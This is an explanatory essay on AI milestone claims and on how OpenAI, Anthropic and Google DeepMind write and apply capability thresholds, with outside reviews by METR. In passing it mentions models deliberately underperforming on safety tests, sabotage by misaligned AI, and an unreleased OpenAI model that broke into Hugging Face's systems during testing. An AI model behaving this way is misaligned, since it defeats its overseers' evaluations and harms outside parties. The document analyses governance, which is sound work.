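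### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point and time, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* an outside force, such as stirring. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to a basic question about them. If a three-dimensional flow starts out smooth, does it stay smooth for ever, or can the speed become infinite at some moment?

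On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The theorem is proved, and a computer has checked the proof.

It also answers the prize question as the institute posed it. The official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and a proof of any one qualifies for the prize. In two of them, smooth flows with no outside force always stay smooth, one for a fluid filling all of space and the other for a flow that repeats periodically. In the other two, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI therefore met a criterion that an outsider had written 26 years earlier.

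The force is also a good example of why people must read the formal statement. Suppose that it had left out the requirement that *f* be smooth. Anyone could then pick a velocity field that becomes infinite at noon, choose any pressure, and rearrange the equation to get

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*p*.

If the chosen field satisfies ∇·*u* = 0, it solves the equations, because *f* is defined as whatever makes them balance. Lean would accept this proof, but the result would be worthless because the force generally also becomes infinite at noon. The hard part is keeping the force smooth while the flow breaks down. A mathematician can read the definitions to check that a formal statement requires a smooth force, which is far less work than reading the proof.

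OpenAI's theorem left open whether a fluid's speed can become infinite with no outside force, which many people who cared about the problem wanted to know. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20, with heavy AI assistance, that it can. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes this result and a similar one by Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions. The unforced Navier-Stokes result would also have met the prize criterion, because zero counts as a smooth force.

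For ten weeks, OpenAI had solved the prize problem but not the more natural problem behind it. Fefferman had included the force in the prize rules, so OpenAI had not made the problem easier. But a newspaper reader who learned only that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" would probably have thought that the more natural problem was solved too.

### Credit and purpose

A valid proof does not show where its ideas came from. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool during the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets, in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), report both sides.

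Evidence that could help to settle this includes training data, usage logs and internal messages, and OpenAI holds most of it. IBM was in a somewhat similar position in 1997, when Kasparov wanted the logs that would show how Deep Blue had chosen its moves. But Kasparov's suspicion cast doubt on the result itself, whereas the Navier–Stokes theorem is true whoever thought of the method. The answer does affect OpenAI's claim about its system, because it is less impressive for agents to develop a borrowed idea than to start from nothing.

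Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, questioned the choice of task in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

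The medallists concede the result, so they are not changing the standard after the fact. Murray Campbell had made a similar complaint about the checkers proof, which could not explain what it "knows". A proof of a theorem offers more than a table of winning moves, because mathematicians can study it and reuse its methods. But that work takes time, and a company gets most of its publicity on the day it announces the result. The medallists' objection seems to me a good way to judge how much the solution is worth, but not whether OpenAI solved the problem.

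### Declaring general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has neither a marking scheme nor a formal statement, and OpenAI has described it in several ways.

| Date | Where | What AGI means |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| 2023 | Agreement with Microsoft, as The Information reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
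| October 2025 | Chief executive Sam Altman | A transition, not a single point |
| September 2026 | President Greg Brockman | A "mission concept or spiritual concept" |

For several years the definition of AGI had financial consequences, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI's board was to decide when that had happened, although the company stood to gain from declaring it. In October 2025 the two companies announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had done so.

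The panel would have been a real check, since it stood between two companies with opposite interests. It seems to have lost its purpose within a year. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Neither company needs a panel to decide whether AGI has been reached now that no payment or licence depends on it.

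Brockman spoke at a press briefing on September 3, 2026, for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether the model could mark AGI's arrival, Brockman said, "I think it might be about this model." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

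Reporters turned this into claims of different strength, and OpenAI got the benefit of declaring AGI without making a declaration it could be held to. Horne (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, attributed the claim to Brockman without qualification.

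To meet the Charter's definition, the company would need to show that Astra beats people at most economically valuable work with a high degree of autonomy. At the launch, it showed the model formatting a contract, building a 3D game and booking a tennis court, and reported records on several scientific tests. These tasks are impressive and varied but not a representative sample of economically valuable work. Nobody has published a test of the Charter's definition, and designing one would be hard without first agreeing on which jobs to count and how much supervision to allow.

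### The automated research intern

In October 2025, Altman had already said that OpenAI would aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI also had a nearer target, an automated research intern by September 2026. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman as saying it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by then.

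OpenAI took a risk by publicly naming a date, since it could then fail to meet it. But the target did not include a list of tasks or a required success rate, whereas IBM's engineers had drawn Watson's target as a region on a graph. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered a rough definition in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). He described a system to which one could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days".

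On September 6, OpenAI declared the target met. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines an intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", "including" some that would take an experienced person a few days. The length of the tasks matches Pachocki's version. The definition adds that the tasks be well defined and that a person direct the work, though most people would expect both conditions to apply to a human intern. The word "including" matters more, because a system could meet the definition by completing a few of the long tasks, even if it failed at most of them.

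Gear Live (2026) objected that one company had set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded it. OpenAI did acknowledge as much with the phrase "according to our measurements", and it published some of those measurements:

- By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices.
- Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
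- Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the available computing power had also grown.
- Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

The first three measure activity. The second counts running time, as Popular AI (2026) correctly pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, so an agent that spends a night on a failed experiment adds to the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead described it as more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

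OpenAI calculated the success rates, which bear directly on the claim, by having an AI classifier decide whether each task had succeeded and leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. A follow-up in November, which The Rundown AI summarised, gave figures for tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
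| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Even taken at face value, the figures stop at one working day, and the definition concerns tasks of a few days. As a rough guide, suppose that a three-day task consists of three one-day stages, that an agent completes each without help 35% of the time, and that the stages are independent. It would then finish the whole task alone in

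0.35³ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% of attempts. Real stages are not independent, and OpenAI's definition allows a person to put the agent back on course between them, which would raise the figure a great deal. The calculation does suggest that human direction was doing much of the work on long tasks.

OpenAI's claim is probably true as worded, because the wording is so easy to satisfy. Some of its researchers said in the November study that its coding tool, Codex, had helped generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more than an intern's work. Others complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". Altman left out the qualifications when he told OpenAI's developer conference on September 29, "We now have an AI research intern", the line from which Constantin (2026) takes its title.

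Willison joked that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, was OpenAI's "new AGI". Self-improvement is easier to measure than AGI, and outsiders have started to measure it at Anthropic. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI's research-intern claim has had no comparable outside assessment. The company's safety framework also has a threshold for self-improvement, and OpenAI again decides for itself whether it has reached it.

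## How developers write capability thresholds

OpenAI announced its automated research intern as an achievement, but under its own safety framework, a somewhat better assistant would pose enough risk to require stronger security. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires this security once a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement, meaning that its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

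Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. Each company names a threat, describes a dangerous level of ability in words, chooses proxy tests, allows a margin for error, says who will decide, and sets out the safeguards that follow.

### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's approach to biological weapons shows how these steps fit together. The company tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions:

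- There is a plausible way for AI to bring about the harm.
- Someone can measure the ability involved.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could prevent it once it had begun.

An attack by people with little scientific training meets all five conditions. Dangers that don't meet every condition go on a separate research list, including the danger that a model might deliberately do badly on safety tests.

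OpenAI defines a model as High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do using the tools of 2021. Testing this directly would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so OpenAI uses proxy tests on the stages of the work, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. It decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. If a model scores higher, OpenAI can accept that the model has crossed the threshold or order a slower investigation, such as a laboratory study.

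Proxy tests are better evidence that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it, but one that answers them all may still be little help to someone doing the work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators in California and the European Union, acknowledges that passing some tests does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. Similarly, passing New York's school science exam did not establish that a system understood science.

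Developers have tried several kinds of safety margin to deal with this uncertainty. OpenAI treats a test result as the least a model can do, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the danger level. Anthropic dropped the buffer in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold.

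Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance that year. Its staff must now use all the evidence to argue that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that fixed tests may miss new risks and that the most accurate tests change often. Those are good reasons to keep replacing tests, but without tests specified in advance, outsiders have no score to hold the company to.

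When OpenAI decides that a model has reached the High capability level in biology, it must secure the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users ask. A higher level, Critical, requires safeguards during development.

### Three frameworks and who decides

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
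|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Threats | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
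| Levels | One threshold for each threat | High and Critical | Critical, with a lower "tracked" level in some areas |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Committees inside Google |

Developers set thresholds for different threats. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, while DeepMind still covers manipulation. OpenAI does cover manipulation in its separate governance framework, where harm counts if one incident causes 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

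DeepMind's new tracked levels prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk is significant but still below the critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. The update also set a higher security standard for misuse risks, with protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped its Low and Medium levels a year earlier, saying they had played no part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of that change, argued that the lower levels had given people a scale for comparing models. Lower levels also provide a warning, since a company with only high thresholds can truthfully report "not reached" for years while its models get steadily closer.

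All three companies leave the final decision to their own people. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can reject its advice or act without it. The board of directors can reverse the leaders' decisions. Google's February 2025 version had internal committees, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, approve the response once a model set off an alert.

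Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway.

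Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, but whether a review is required depends largely on the company's own judgment. It must get a full external review of a risk report if it concludes that a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. The trust can also request a review at any time. If it doesn't, and Anthropic finds that no model has crossed the threshold, no review is required. OpenAI promises less. It offers outside testing where it thinks a model needs it and "when available and feasible".

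### Six versions of one threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more than almost anything else in its policy.

| Version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None for AI research, but one for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up the growth of AI systems |
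| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the pace of progress in AI's abilities, as distinct from doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but not met if overall progress is steady or slowing |

Anthropic dropped the lower of the two 2025 levels within a year. By February 2026, it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached that level, and wrote that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured ones. A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings now covers sabotage, the main concern at the lower level.

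Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification. It wrote on its update page that the new wording does not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's change log it described "some substantive changes" to match what it had meant. Both descriptions may be fair, since the February wording was ambiguous. But doubling researchers' productivity is much easier than doubling the pace of progress, so the April wording raised the threshold for anyone who had taken the February wording to refer to productivity.

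### Two routes to the threshold

Under version 3.4, one of the two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would count. Allowing the higher cost is cautious because running a model of a given ability usually gets cheaper. But models could do nearly all the research and still fall short, so the requirement to replace everyone is not cautious.

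The other route is a doubling in the pace of progress. The policy illustrates this with a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make AI systems

3 × 3 = 9

times larger in effect. Doubling the pace means making two years of such progress in one, and because each year multiplies the last, the result is

9 × 9 = 81,

not 18.

The same figures show why doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast, because they may have to wait for computing time or run out of easy ideas. Suppose, generously, that algorithms did improve twice as fast, so that they became nine times as efficient in a year instead of three. If computing power still grew threefold, the total would be

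3 × 9 = 27.

On this scale, that is a year and a half of ordinary progress. To reach 81 without extra growth in computing power, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, an improvement that normally takes three years.

Anthropic must also think it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Gains from hiring more people or buying more chips do not count. It must also seem likely that progress will speed up further if the trend continues.

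The July revision dealt with the possibility that AI might be speeding up research while something else slowed it down. The pace must now be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. If *g* is the actual yearly gain, *w* the expected gain without AI's help and *p* the best past gain, the pace has doubled only if

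*g* ≥ *w*² and *g* ≥ *p*².

Suppose past progress was ninefold a year, but a chip shortage would now cut it to threefold without AI's help. If AI brings it back to ninefold, AI has doubled the pace, because two years of threefold gains multiply to ninefold (3² = 9). But the threshold is not met, because it requires double the past pace, which would be an 81-fold gain in a year (9² = 81).

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, and a steady trend might simply continue. That makes sense for runaway acceleration, but this route no longer detects another danger, which is that humans could lose track of research done mostly by AI systems even if the overall pace stayed the same. The timing was also awkward. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the models covered by the company's next risk report, according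 to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

The policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this matters because the research behind a faster trend has already happened by the time test results show it. Anthropic used this provision in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold. The disadvantage is that outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it is based on.

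### OpenAI's levels for self-improvement

| Threshold | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | Security research, records of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, public risk reports |
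| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a fivefold pace for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

High measures how much AI helps researchers, much like the reading of its own threshold that Anthropic rejected in April. Anthropic's doubling is probably a good deal harder to reach, and Critical is harder still. At Anthropic's example rate, a full year at five times the pace would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, compared with 81 times at double the pace. One of the critical levels in DeepMind's 2025 versions is AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. That is narrower than replacing an entire research staff, but the cost limit is stricter than Anthropic's.

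A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in either of two ways. The first is to be a superhuman scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because such a system could exist before progress sped up. The second, which it calls a lagging indicator, is to produce an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The model must also keep up the faster pace "sustainably for several months".

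The obvious criticism is that such evidence arrives too late. If "several months" means 13 weeks, OpenAI would go through about three generations of models before it met the test, making as much progress as it would have in 65 weeks at the 2024 pace. The rule to stop development would take effect only then, even though it exists because new risks could appear faster than the company could deal with them.

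OpenAI could avoid the delay by relying on the leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, but its framework does not define one or give a way to recognise one. That leaves the later test as the more precise one. OpenAI could also treat the threshold as crossed when it can no longer rule that out, as it has done elsewhere.

The safeguards for Critical are vaguer than the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified them. The requirement to halt until they exist is strict as written, but OpenAI also decides which safeguards will be adequate, and therefore when it can resume.

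### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

From 2023 Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Earlier versions of the policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described the lower levels in detail but left the fourth and higher ones largely undefined.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced this with two lists for each threshold. One contains the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, though Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

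The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research. It recommends that developers be able to argue strongly that even a state-backed team could not steal or misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider could either, including the chief executive. The company plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of important work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings. A developer could complete all of these useful activities and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

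In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to have a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
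- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were putting competitiveness and economic growth first.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had found that its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because those with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It could have technically kept its commitment by defining the levels it had not yet defined loosely enough to meet easily, but said this would have gone against the policy's intention.

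Weak proxy tests make it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this ambiguity does not explain why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The ambiguity made it harder to persuade governments and competitors, but Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, at reasonable cost. The argument about competition explains most of the decision, and it would apply just as much if the tests were perfectly clear.

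The security argument is also weaker than it looks, because RAND's finding is about its fifth security level, while Anthropic currently recommends roughly the fourth for automated research. The fourth level may still be too hard for one company to reach, but the quotation is not evidence of that.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the move away from "hard commitments" in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the change to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly corrects the belief that the old policy was binding, but it also means that a similar promise from any developer depends on the company's willingness to keep it when that becomes difficult.

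*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, sided narrowly with Anthropic. It argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow, and that the new risk reports are valuable, though they still rely largely on the company's own account. It also raised the concern that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

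Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety measures, provided it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, the company says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

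In February, Anthropic mainly changed what happens when a model meets the criterion, rather than the criterion itself, and it did so before announcing that any model had met it. Announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the promise. But the old commitment would have mattered most at the higher thresholds, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models approached them.

### Changes since July 2026

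Anthropic's version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing policy proposals on the speed of AI research, because rules that only stop the release of dangerous models may not be enough.

The latest version of DeepMind's safety framework is still 3.1. The company's October 2026 safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* assesses the model against both critical and tracked capability levels.

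OpenAI is replacing its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not done so by August 2026, when it found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives as another reason that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during testing.

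On November 18, OpenAI published safeguards for research, use inside the company and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These rules are more concrete than the 2025 framework's rules for Critical models, but OpenAI wrote them after it had a model that might need them.

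## How developers decide whether a threshold has been crossed

A determination is a developer's formal decision that a model, or the company as a whole, has or has not crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several since 2025. In two of them, the company acted because it could not tell whether a threshold had been crossed.

| Date | Developer and danger | Determination | What followed |
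|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, biological weapons | Cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 is over the threshold | Stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, automated research | Claude Opus 4.6 is below the threshold | Continued monitoring |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, automated research | AI has not yet doubled the pace of research | A critical outside review in November |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI, cyberattacks | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Tighter security and a pause in some internal work |
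| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI, cyberattacks | Astra is Critical | Release two days later, with limits on its cyber abilities |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic, automated research | Threshold met, judging by expected future models | Anthropic is "evaluating the implications" |

### Biology: acting on doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for such help, though it had not concluded that it had. Proxy tests rarely prove that a model is dangerous, so a company that waits for proof may not act until someone has done harm. If the model is in fact below the threshold, the main downsides of acting early are the money spent and some needless refusals.

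Anthropic decided model by model. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4, which knew noticeably less biology and chemistry, under the older and lighter protections, while Opus 4.6 had the stronger ones. The stronger protections include classifiers that check conversations in real time, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, manual vetting of exempt users, and controls against theft of the model. For a separate threshold, on weapons unlike any that exist, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help even well-resourced teams. It rated that risk low "but with substantial uncertainty".

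The May 2025 decision was cautious, but Anthropic did not fully carry it out for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers were not running on those contractor conversations until April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 risk report. A reader who knew only about the decision would have assumed that the safeguards covered everyone.

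### Opus 4.6: a sound conclusion on weak evidence

In the February report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could do long software tasks to a high standard but was "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the only one of the report's four dangers to get that rating without a qualification. Yet in the same month Anthropic admitted that ruling out even its lower, entry-level threshold had taken more subjective assessments than it wanted.

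Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model. The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

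METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had looked for full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research first. Nine months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of faster progress, even though it did not think its newest model was close to replacing its researchers.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. The tests are better evidence than the lack of public reports, since a company that had automated a field of research might well keep it secret.

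The review led to corrections. METR published its assessment of the report as it first received it, together with an updated assessment, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. The two organisations had earlier worked this way on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its case that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage.

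### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15. By then the policy defined the threshold mainly as AI doubling the pace of progress. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that other factors had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

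The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models, which outsiders could not test. One of them, Model 2, was for internal use only. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the model it most resembled in general ability. On Anthropic's broad index of capabilities, the gap between them was only about a month of normal progress. A company that relied on the broad index could therefore miss a large gain in the ability that matters most for this threshold.

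The private version of the report was less definite about the factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

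The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. In the policy's own example, ordinary progress makes AI systems nine times larger in effect each year. Doubling the pace gives 9² = 81 times, and multiplying it by 1.97 gives

9^1.97 ≈ 76 times.

After a year, the two differ by 0.03 years of ordinary progress, or about 11 days. No existing measure of AI progress is nearly that precise. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described Anthropic's central estimate, but as METR pointed out, "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

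METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR called an "early warning threshold". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. So the two organisations disagreed less about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold than about how openly it should have said that the judgement was close.

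Anthropic also used a different burden of proof than it had for biology. In May 2025 it acted because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold. In August 2026 it thought a crossing was plausible but still reported that the factor was below two. The biology standard would have counted this as a crossing, and it seems better for an early warning because a warning is of little use if it comes only after the company is sure.

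### What METR saw and readers did not

METR drew its conclusions about August from a larger investigation that ran from August 12 to October 29. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, its own estimates of the speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

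Two earlier METR assessments relied on much less information. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release mainly from information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal report.

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
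|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's information, plus a few METR tests over ten working days | Could review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

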